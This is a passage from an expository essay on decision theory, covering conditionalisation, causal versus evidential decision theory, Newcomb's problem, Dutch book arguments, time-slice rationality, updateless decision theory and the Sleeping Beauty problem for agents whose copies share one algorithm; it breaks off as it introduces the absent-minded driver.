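# Bayesian updating and decisions by agents whose copies share one algorithm

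## Updating, expected utility and logically linked choices

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally under uncertainty. An agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and revises them on new evidence by a fixed rule, conditionalisation. It then picks the act whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average utility. In the usual textbook case, a single agent chooses once, in one place.

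Some agents' choices are tied to choices made elsewhere. A person might have an exact duplicate, or face someone who has already simulated her choice, and a computer program might run on several machines at once. Two machines that run the same program on the same input give the same output, even though no signal passes between them. Decision theorists disagree about whether such agents should still update by Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility.

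### Conditionalisation

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before the evidence in question. When the agent learns E, conditionalisation replaces the prior probability of each hypothesis H by

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

provided that P(E) was not zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the procedure into two steps. The agent first drops every possibility that conflicts with E to probability zero, then scales up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to one. If the agent thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another, it still does so afterwards.

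Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates the rule with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before the first draw, the probability that the second ball will be red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, that probability becomes 4/9, which is the prior probability of two reds (5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9) divided by the prior probability of a red first ball (1/2).

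### Expected utility, actions and policies

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P_A(o) × U(o),

where U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* the worked case is a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella gives utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home gives 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking it is therefore worth 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

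Suppose the walker will also receive a weather forecast. She can wait for it, update, and then choose an action, or she can settle beforehand on a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability of each action) to every observation she could make. Evaluation before the evidence arrives is called ex ante, and evaluation afterwards is called ex post. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante standpoint by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time.

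In ordinary cases the two procedures agree. Suppose the forecast will be "rain" with probability 0.6 and "dry" with probability 0.4, and that rain follows a "rain" forecast five times in six and a "dry" forecast one time in four. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in either case. Leaving it is worth about 1.7 after a "rain" forecast and 7.5 after a "dry" one, so the walker takes it in the first case and leaves it in the second. Before the forecast, the policy of following it is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6. Always taking the umbrella is worth 5, never taking it is worth 4, and doing the opposite of the forecast policy is worth 3. The best policy therefore consists of the same actions she would choose after updating.

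The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation: the probability of that observation times the expected utility, given that observation, of the action the policy assigns to it. Each action appears in only one term, so an agent that maximizes every term also maximizes the sum. This argument assumes that what the agent would do after one observation has no bearing on what happens after another, which can be false when the agent has copies or when something predicts its choices.

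### Two readings of expected utility

Decision theorists agree that the probabilities P_A(o) must reflect how outcomes depend on acts, but they disagree about what sort of dependence counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why dependence matters with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely.

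Evidential decision theory (EDT) sets P_A(o) equal to the ordinary conditional probability P(o | A), the probability of the outcome o given that the agent does A. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act causes. The agent lists the states outside its causal influence, keeps its present probability for each, and adds up the probabilities of those in which A would lead to o. The two theories agree when the act gives no evidence about these states.

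They come apart in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. An agent and its copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A CDT agent cannot affect what happens in the other room, so it assigns some probability q to the copy cooperating and holds q fixed. Cooperating has an expected utility of 3q, and defecting has an expected utility of 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2. Defecting is better by 2 whatever q is, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 2.

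An agent that follows EDT instead considers what each act would indicate about its copy's choice. The copy is certain to choose the same act, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. Both therefore cooperate and get 3 each. If the other player is an imperfect copy that makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 2r + 5(1 − r), so the agent cooperates whenever r exceeds 5/6.

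Defenders and critics of CDT both accept this arithmetic. Defenders point out that an agent whose copy cooperates would have got 5 by defecting. Critics answer that no agent with an exact copy ever gets that 5. Leslie (1991) took the critics' side. He argued that someone who has an exact double in the other half of the universe and wants a bird killed there need only throw a stone here. He coined the word "quasi-causes" for the link between the throw and the bird's death. He held that this is not true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

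### Newcomb's problem

The same clash has a more famous form, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

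An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, since its choice can't change the contents and two boxes always hold a thousand dollars more than one. An agent that follows EDT takes one. Cooper and colleagues give expected values of 750,000 dollars for one-boxing and 251,000 for two-boxing when the predictor is right only three times in four.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In Newcomb's problem, he argued, the prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. The problem requires only that the million depend on the result of some process that could warrant a prediction, even if nobody forms a belief about what the agent will do. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. Another person in the same predicament is already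 a replica of sorts, though often a poor one. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the other prisoner serves as that replica, and each prisoner gets the million if and only if the other declines the thousand.

The copies' payoffs have this structure. Defecting adds 2 to the agent's payoff whatever the copy does, like the thousand dollars in the transparent box. The copy's cooperation adds 3 whatever the agent does, like the million. Lewis also worked out that the two theories disagree only when the average reliability of the process exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r now stands for the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. This threshold is 0.5005 for a thousand and a million, and 5/6 for 2 and 3, which matches the figure found above.

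Lewis thought it rational to defect, and to take both boxes, even for someone certain that the other player will make the same choice. Other defenders of CDT concede that it may be rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. For these causalists, the best plan can therefore differ from the best act, depending on when the plan is made. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner who makes plans at any later time will still plan to take both boxes.

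### Three kinds of logical link

A logical link between two choices holds because of what their algorithms compute, so it is narrower than correlation. For example, a disease and a tempting habit may be correlated because one underlying condition causes both, even though nothing in the body computes the patient's decision. Dai's post offers a useful way to describe logical links by treating the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y.

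Choices are most tightly linked when agents run the same program on the same input. Any process that runs program S on input X gets the same output Y, as exact copies do in the prisoner's dilemma. If the copies can toss independent coins, they share a probability p of cooperating but may act differently. Each copy's expected payoff is then 2 + p, which is highest when p = 1, so certain cooperation is still the best policy they could share.

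Copies can also run the same program on different inputs. For example, one might wake in a red room and the other in a blue one. They can act differently, but the same program determines both actions, and a policy for that program specifies an action for each room. The same logical link exists between S and a predictor that works out what S would do on an input S never receives.

Finally, different programs may have logically related outputs. Dai mentions a program that always returns the same output as S, one that returns only the first bit of that output, and one that agrees with S on only some inputs. The dependence can also be looser. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason very similarly. In one version, Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Even if Dorothea is certain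 to cooperate, she gives only a 5/6 probability that Theodora will too.

An agent may find such links hard to detect. Another program's output is a mathematical fact, but the agent may not have done the computation needed to learn it. The standard theory cannot represent this logical uncertainty, because coherent probabilities must assign 1 to every logical truth. Dai assumed that the agent has a subroutine for "mathematical intuition" and called the underlying problem open.

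### Self-locating uncertainty

An agent with copies may also not know which one it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's example of an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. He reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building, but still does not know that he is Lingens or where in it he is. Lewis imagined two gods who each know every fact about their world except which god they are. Such self-locating uncertainty concerns one's place or time within a world, and a complete description of the world would not remove it.

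Beliefs about the current time cause trouble for conditionalisation even without copies. At half past eleven, a professor is certain that it is not yet noon. Conditionalisation never lowers a probability of 1, so the professor would still be certain of this at noon and would miss a noon meeting. The same encyclopedia entry reports a consensus that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented for such beliefs, but the proposals differ. Copies add a further difficulty because one possible world may contain more of them than another, and philosophers disagree about whether the extra copies should make that world more probable.

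### The question

Suppose an agent has a prior, a utility function and an algorithm that maps each observation to an action, and that the same algorithm, or a logically related one, also runs elsewhere. When the agent makes an observation, should it conditionalise on it and then maximise expected utility, or does rationality require a more general procedure that matches the standard one only when no such algorithm runs elsewhere?

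Either half of the standard theory could be at fault without the other. The copies in the prisoner's dilemma learn nothing before they choose, so their problem lies wholly in the rule that turns beliefs into a choice. The professor has a problem before there is anything to decide, and it lies in the rule for revising beliefs. Harder cases involve both rules, and there it is less obvious which one to blame. Five positions are on offer:

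- Conditionalisation needs no change, and an agent with copies should revise its beliefs as any other agent does.
- Copies need only the right beliefs about which one they are, and can then choose by the causal effects of their acts.
- The agent should update on what it observes, but choose as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, as in functional decision theory (FDT).
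- The agent should choose the action or policy that is best by its prior, without first conditioning on the observation, as in updateless decision theory (UDT).
- Expected utility itself must give way to a more general rule of choice.

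## The view that conditionalisation needs no change

Four arguments for conditionalisation purport to show that an agent who plans to revise its beliefs in some other way will have inconsistent preferences, lose money for certain, waste free information, or expect to be less accurate than it could be. All four were developed with a single, uncopied agent in mind, and each has a premise that can fail when the agent's choice is logically linked to something elsewhere. Defenders of the standard theory answer that these failures concern what the agent should do in advance, not what it should believe once it has the evidence.

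### Consistent preferences

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. He proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived Bayes' rule along with expected utility. His agent has one preference ranking before any evidence arrives and a further ranking for each event E it might learn. Two axioms connect them:

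- **Dynamic consistency.** If two acts have the same outcomes in every state outside E, the agent prefers one to the other after learning E exactly when it did so before.
- **Consequentialism.** If two acts have the same outcomes in every state inside E, the agent is indifferent between them after learning E.

The economist Galanis describes consequentialism as requiring that an agent's preferences after seeing the evidence not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. The remaining axioms follow Savage's. For instance, the agent can rank any two acts, and the size of the prize does not affect which of two events it would rather bet on.

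The two axioms together imply Savage's "sure-thing principle", which says that a preference between two acts does not depend on the outcomes they share. Suppose acts f and g have the same outcomes outside E, and f* and g* are the acts that result from changing those outcomes in the same way for both. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f to g now exactly when it would after learning E. By consequentialism, after learning E it is indifferent between f and f*, and between g and g*, so it then prefers f to g exactly when it prefers f* to g*. By dynamic consistency again, it prefers f* to g* after learning E exactly when it does now. The agent therefore prefers f to g now exactly when it prefers f* to g* now. Given the other axioms, Savage's theorem then provides a probability function P and a utility function U.

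Bayes' rule takes one more step. To compare f with g after learning E, splice them into an act that has f's outcomes inside E and g's outside. By consequentialism, the comparison after E is the same as one between the spliced act and g. Those two agree outside E, so by dynamic consistency the agent ranks them as it did before the evidence. The terms outside E cancel, and the agent prefers f exactly when

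the sum over s in E of P(s) × U(f(s)) > the sum over s in E of P(s) × U(g(s)).

Dividing both sides by P(E) replaces each P(s) with P(s | E), so the agent maximises expected utility using its conditionalised probabilities. Conversely, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and keeps the same attitude to risk will be dynamically consistent, as Siniscalchi (2011) explains.

A logical link between an agent's choice and a prediction of it can make splicing impossible. Splicing works for the walker who follows the forecast, because what she does after one forecast does not affect what happens after the other. It fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The first box holds a thousand dollars. A predictor who never errs has put a million in the second if he expected the agent, on seeing the million, to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent that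 would take only the second box gets a million, and an agent that would take both finds the second empty and gets a thousand. The two plans differ only in what the agent does on seeing the million, but no available act changes that without also changing whether the agent sees the million, so Ghirardato's derivation cannot start.

Updating then reverses the agent's preference, which violates dynamic consistency. Before looking, the agent expects the plan of taking one box to earn $999,000 more than the plan of taking both. If it sees the million, it becomes certain that the million is there, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

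### The diachronic Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who regards each bet as fair. David Lewis devised a "diachronic" version, with bets at different times, against agents that plan to violate conditionalisation. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis.

Suppose that an agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and gives H a probability of 0.8 conditional on E, but plans to move to 0.6 for H on learning E. A bookie who knows of the plan proposes three trades. The agent pays 0.80 today for a bet that returns 1 if H is true, with a refund if E turns out false. It also pays 0.10 today for a bet that returns 0.20 if E is true. If it then learns E, it sells the bet on H back for 0.60. Its gains and losses are:

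| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet on H at 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Buys the side bet on E at 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sells the bet on H at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | no sale |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each trade is fair by the agent's probabilities at the time. The agent loses 0.20 by moving from 0.8 to 0.6 if E is true, and the side bet spreads that loss so that it is the same whether or not E is true. If the agent planned to move above 0.8 instead, the bookie would reverse the two trades on H and keep the side bet in the same direction, adjusting its size to the new gap. Rabinowicz describes the bookie in such arguments as clever but no better informed than the agent.

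A bookie can't guarantee that an agent that conditionalises will lose money by betting with it today and again tomorrow. Skyrms explains why in *The Value of Knowledge*. Whatever the bookie could win this way, he could also win by making conditional bets today. If the agent's present probabilities obey the probability axioms, no set of bets made today can guarantee it a loss.

The table includes only the bets, so it is complete only if nothing else depends on whether the agent would make the third trade. Suppose a predictor pays the agent 1 if E is false and he has worked out that the agent would have sold at 0.60 had it learned E. The plan then yields −0.10 if E is true and 0.90 if E is false, an expected value of 0.40 by the agent's prior. An agent that would refuse the third trade has only two fair bets, with an expected value of zero. The agent therefore does better with the plan, even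 though the plan would be a mistake without the predictor.

A defender of conditionalisation can accept all of this. The predictor pays for the sale whatever the agent believes. An agent could conditionalise, keep its credence of 0.8, and arrange beforehand to make the sale, knowing that it will lose on the sale. The example shows only that a plan can lose on the bets without being irrational.

The argument also depends on what evidence the agent could receive. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems behind these Dutch books need substantial assumptions about that evidence. In each column of the table, the agent learns one thing, either that E is true or that E is false. But when copies in the same world wake in rooms of different colours, one learns "my room is red" and another learns "my room is blue", so no single column describes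 them both.

### The value of free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who conditionalises never lowers the expected utility of its decision by first collecting free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The umbrella example is an instance of the result, since the free forecast raised the value of the walker's decision from 5 to 6.

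The proof compares two formulas. Let the possible results of an experiment be e₁, e₂ and so on, and let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of act A by the probabilities conditional on e. If the experiment has no influence on the states that matter, then choosing now is worth

the maximum over A of [the sum over e of P(e) × EU(A | e)],

and choosing after the experiment is worth

the sum over e of P(e) × [the maximum over A of EU(A | e)].

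An agent that waits for the result can choose the best act for that result instead of using one act for every result. It therefore can't do worse than if it chose now, and it does better unless the same act is best whatever the result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain.

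Skyrms identifies two assumptions. The first is that the experiment leaves the world as it was. He recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is, and so uses it up. The second is that the agent is certain it will conditionalise on the result and then choose the best act. Someone who updates correctly but then always picks the worst act has good reason to avoid learning the result.

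Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory in a variant of Newcomb's problem. The experimenter offers to let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing, and warns that her predictions are just as reliable for people who accept. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes once it has looked. If the experimenter's predictions are right three times in four, looking would cut the agent's expected winnings from $750,000 to $251,000. The agent therefore turns down the offer, and would even pay to avoid looking.

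Looking does not harm a causal agent, because it planned to take both boxes anyway. Skyrms proves more generally that Good's theorem holds under causal decision theory if the information is free and the results only inform the agent about the state of the world. A defender of the standard theory can therefore keep the theorem by interpreting expected utility causally. But the causal agent still collects an average of 251,000 dollars whether or not it looks.

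### Accuracy

The bets and the free forecast give practical reasons for a rule about belief. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains how P. M. Brown's practical argument turns into an argument about truth. Brown measured the utility of an updating rule in a given world by the utility of the act that an agent using the rule would choose there. The accuracy argument instead scores the agent's probabilities by how close they are to the truth. In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Greaves and Wallace proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises expected "epistemic utility", which depends on the actual state of the world and on the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states.

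A common way to score a probability is by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Take the agent from the Dutch book, who gives H a probability of 0.8 conditional on E. If it plans to adopt a probability x on learning E, its expected penalty in that case is

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)².

The penalty is smallest at x = 0.8, where it is 0.16. At x = 0.6 it is 0.20. So an agent that cares only about accuracy, and judges its plans by its prior, will plan to conditionalise. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) seeks a stronger result, that an agent that violates conditionalisation does worse than some alternative in every possible world, not just on average.

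The calculation holds the probability of H given E at 0.8 while x varies, which may be impossible if H concerns what a copy believes. Suppose that a lamp will light if and only if the agent's copy, with the same evidence, gives more than 0.7 to the proposition that it will light. An agent that settles on 0.8 can infer that its copy has done so too, and hence that the lamp will light, so its probability is too low by 0.2. Settling on 1 would be perfectly accurate, but so would settling on 0, because the lamp would then stay dark. The accuracy argument therefore no longer singles out one answer. Conditionalisation is still possible, since an agent certain beforehand that it will settle on 1 already has a prior probability of 1 that the lamp will light.

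### Binding oneself beforehand

In the problem with two transparent boxes, an agent that sees the million has conclusive evidence that it is there. Defenders of the standard theory see no reason for the agent to believe otherwise, and they hold that it should choose based on what it now knows. They say that if it would profit from being the sort of agent that takes one box, it should have become that sort of agent earlier.

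The standard theory can recommend binding oneself without amendment, because doing so is an ordinary act with ordinary effects. Suppose the agent can pay c dollars before the prediction for a device that will stop it from taking the thousand. It gets 1,000,000 − c dollars with the device and 1,000 without it, so it should buy the device at any price below 999,000 dollars. The agent conditionalises throughout, and it has no choice left to make when the million appears.

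Ulysses is the traditional model of an agent who binds himself. As Skyrms describes the case, Ulysses expects the sirens' song to mislead him into believing that the rocks are safe, so he arranges not to hear it, and to be unable to act on it if he does. The agent in front of the boxes, however, expects to learn the truth, and benefits from binding itself only because the predictor responds to the binding.

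The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan "choosable" if an agent sure of following it could rationally settle on it in advance, and "implementable" if at each point the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Dynamic consistency requires every choosable plan to be implementable, and vice versa. Taking only the million is choosable before the prediction, but without a device it is not implementable, at least for an agent that updates on what it sees. Advocates of "resolute choice" say the agent should carry out its plan because it adopted the plan. Defenders of the standard theory reject this.

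Needing a commitment device is awkward for anyone who defends conditionalisation on grounds of consistency. In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) argue that an agent who foresees a change in its preferences may pay a fee to commit itself to its present plan, and will end up worse off than if its preferences had been stable. They take this as a reason to think that rationality requires dynamic consistency. An agent that buys the device is in this position, since an agent that would leave the thousand without one gets the full million and pays no fee. Defenders can reply that the fee is the cost of dealing with someone who rewards irrational acts, and that it may be small. They have less to offer an agent that has no device, or that learns of the problem after the predictor has acted.

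### Time-slice rationality

The defence so far has assumed that a rational agent need not act on its earlier preferences. Brian Hedden gives a general argument for this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that a person's relation to herself at other times is much like her relation to other people. The first part of his view, "Synchronicity", is that the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times. The second, "Impartiality", is that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

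One of Hedden's reasons comes from a case with copies. A machine in New York scans a woman and destroys her body, then builds an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both, as one, or as neither. Hedden argues that the Los Angeles duplicate can decide what to believe without settling this, because only her present evidence matters. Conditionalisation as usually stated relates a person's new probabilities to her own old ones, so it constrains the duplicate only if she is the woman who entered the machine.

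Hedden therefore rejects the diachronic Dutch book argument. He accepts that the bets guarantee a loss, but denies that this shows the agent to be irrational. As in the prisoner's dilemma, two people can each act rationally and still reach a result that both like less than another available one. Here the two players are the agent's earlier and later selves. Given its own credences, the earlier self does best to take the first bets, whatever the later self does, and the later self does best, given its credences, to sell. They share goals but disagree about which bets are likely to pay. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, bases the same reply on the claim that a theory of practical rationality evaluates single decisions, not the sequences of acts to which they belong.

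This answer relies on the common view that neither prisoner is irrational to defect. Evidential decision theorists reject that view when the prisoners are exact copies. An earlier and a later self are not exact copies, since they have different evidence, but they may well run the same program on different inputs. The standard theory and its rivals disagree about whether this link gives the later self a reason to keep to the earlier plan.

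Hedden proposes replacing conditionalisation with a rule that depends only on a person's evidence at one time. Let P be the uniquely rational prior. A person whose total evidence is E should give each hypothesis H the probability P(H | E). As long as she only gains evidence, this agrees with ordinary conditionalisation, because conditionalising P on E₁ and then on E₂ gives the same result as conditionalising it on both at once. The rules differ when she loses evidence, for example by forgetting what she had for breakfast. Hedden's rule lets her become unsure of it, while conditionalisation would keep her certain.

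A defender of the standard theory who adopts this view can no longer argue that rational agents must conditionalise because they would otherwise lose money over time or reverse their preferences, since she has denied that such failures are irrational. She must instead rely on the claim that there is a single rational response to any body of evidence, which many epistemologists doubt. If several priors were permissible, Hedden's rule alone would let a physicist switch between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day. Hedden suggests that when considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power conflict, a rational person should hold a set of probability functions rather than pick one.

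Other philosophers think rationality does make some demands across time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one, the demand to fill in the details of a plan one has made only in outline.

### DiGiovanni's case against updatelessness

Anthony DiGiovanni applies Hedden's view to updateless decision theory in an online essay. He imagines someone who thinks about the two transparent boxes at time 0, before the prediction, and sees them at time 1. Her earlier self wants her later self to take one box. If the earlier self can bind the later one, she should, and she needs only ordinary reasoning to see this. But merely intending that the later self will take one box does not bind her or oblige her to comply, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

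One objection is that the two selves share the same values, so the later self must also want the million. DiGiovanni agrees that she does. But she can already see whether the million is there, and nothing she decides now can make its presence more likely. He writes that if she is not bound, the earlier self is at fault.

Updateless theorists would say that the later self is choosing a policy for such situations, and that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only when the policy is judged by the prior, which leaves the contents of the boxes uncertain. He argues that judging the later self by the prior assumes that updatelessness is correct. An updateless theorist could answer that judging her by her present evidence assumes the opposite. In further support of his view, DiGiovanni says he can find no independent reason to measure an agent's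 success from any perspective but its own.

He also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach the city. Joe Carlsmith observed that the traveller would gladly rig a bomb to force himself to pay, and asked why he should not just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni compares this to a driver who meets the traveller's mother in the city and demands that she burn five dollars. The mother values his life as much as he does, but he is already safe and burning the money would not help him. However, the comparison leaves out the logical link, because the driver based her decision on what the traveller would do, and nothing suggests that she predicted anything about his mother.

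DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self might have good reason to make herself believe in updatelessness, if that belief would bind her later. He worries that people apply the idea to cases where this reason is missing. Some may overrate their intentions and give up money at time 1, although they could have decided otherwise and so never had the benefits of a real commitment. Others extend updatelessness to logical facts or to their own existence, as though they had once deliberated without knowing whether they would exist. Still others defend views about self-locating probability by citing the losses that a sequence of choices would bring, even where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one.

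## The view that copies need only the right beliefs about which one they are

An agent in front of Newcomb's boxes usually assumes it is the one who will collect the money. If the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, the agent can't be sure of that, because the simulation seems to see the same boxes and reasons in the same way. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that updating and CDT need no changes, and that an agent with copies goes wrong only when it forgets to ask which copy it is.

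Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and loses the thousand in the other box if the agent is real. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars, so an agent that follows CDT takes one box. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal. The argument works only if the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich, since the simulation will never spend any money itself.

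The same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent, a case in which defenders of conditionalisation could offer the agent only a commitment device. An agent that sees the million may be a simulation looking at a simulated million. Suppose it expects to take one box and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, an average gain of $499,000. The agent has conditionalised on everything it observed, but it can no longer be certain that the money is there.

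### Sleeping Beauty

An even split is natural when there is always one simulation and one real agent, but the right split is less clear when the number of copies depends on something the agent doesn't know. Philosophers study this question through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel alike, and Beauty knows the whole plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

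Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once and so has learnt nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because only a third of the wakings would follow heads if the researchers ran the experiment many times. Both divide the probability of tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday, so a halfer gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 each to tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. If someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday, ordinary conditionalisation raises the halfer's probability of heads to 2/3. Some halfers accept this, but "double halfers" keep the probability at 1/2. They find 2/3 absurd because the researchers might not toss the coin until Monday night.

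Generalised thirding extends the thirder's answer to any number of copies. The agent's probability of being in a given situation is

the expected number of times it is in that situation / the expected number of times it is in any situation that matches its present evidence.

A Newcomb predictor who is right three times in four can raise the same puzzle. Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. One-boxing is better by 249,250 dollars for the halfer and by about 332,667 for the thirder. Their dispute therefore makes no practical difference here, though it can when the amounts in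 the two boxes are closer.

### Dutch books against halfers and thirders

Christopher Hitchcock devised a diachronic Dutch book against a Beauty who is a halfer and follows CDT. The bookie sleeps and forgets along with her, so he never knows more than she does. On Sunday he offers a bet on tails, and at every waking he offers a bet on heads. With convenient stakes, Beauty's gains and losses are:

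| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet on heads | no waking | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

At each waking, a halfer who follows CDT holds her other choice fixed and values the bet on heads at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0, so she regards every bet as fair. A thirder who follows CDT refuses the bets, because each is worth 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 to her. A halfer who follows EDT also refuses them, because she reasons that if she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she accepts twice and loses 20.

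The bets therefore don't show that halfing is at fault. *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (Bradley 2007) defends halfing by separating Beauty's credences from her betting odds. These bets give an independent reason to separate them, because the bookie doubles the stakes exactly when Beauty loses.

Rachael Briggs found the opposite weakness in 2010. A thirder who follows EDT gives tails twice the weight of heads in her beliefs, and then counts the tails winnings twice when she chooses. Suppose that at each waking the bookie offers her a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 40 on heads. To her it is worth 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 40 = 0. With a fair bet on Sunday it gives another sure loss:

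| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on heads | +30 | −30 |
| Monday's bet on tails | −40 | +10 |
| Tuesday's bet on tails | no waking | +10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and that evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Conitzer (2015) then found a Dutch book that works against evidential agents whether they are halfers or thirders. It relies on the logical link between runs of one program on different inputs.

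Suppose Beauty always wakes twice. On tails, she wakes once in a white room and once in a black one, in random order. On heads, she wakes once in a grey room and once in a room that has an even chance of being white or black. When she finds herself in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that tails has probability 2/3, because she was certain to wake in a white room on tails but had only an even chance of doing so on heads. The bookie makes the waking offers from the second table, but only in white and black rooms. If Beauty treats accepting in a white room as evidence that she accepts in a black one, each bet is again worth 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 40 = 0 to her, and she loses 10 for certain. A causal thirder refuses the bet.

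In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the general method behind these arguments, which is to invent a decision problem, work out what each set of beliefs would lead Beauty to do, and ask whether those acts look reasonable from the outside. But every such argument tests a rule of belief together with a rule of choice. Someone who already accepts CDT can use the bets to argue for thirding, but someone undecided about both rules learns only which pairs to avoid.

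### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved the result on which this position rests. Their central example is a man driving home at night on a motorway with two exits that look the same. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and if he misses both he ends up at a motel (1).

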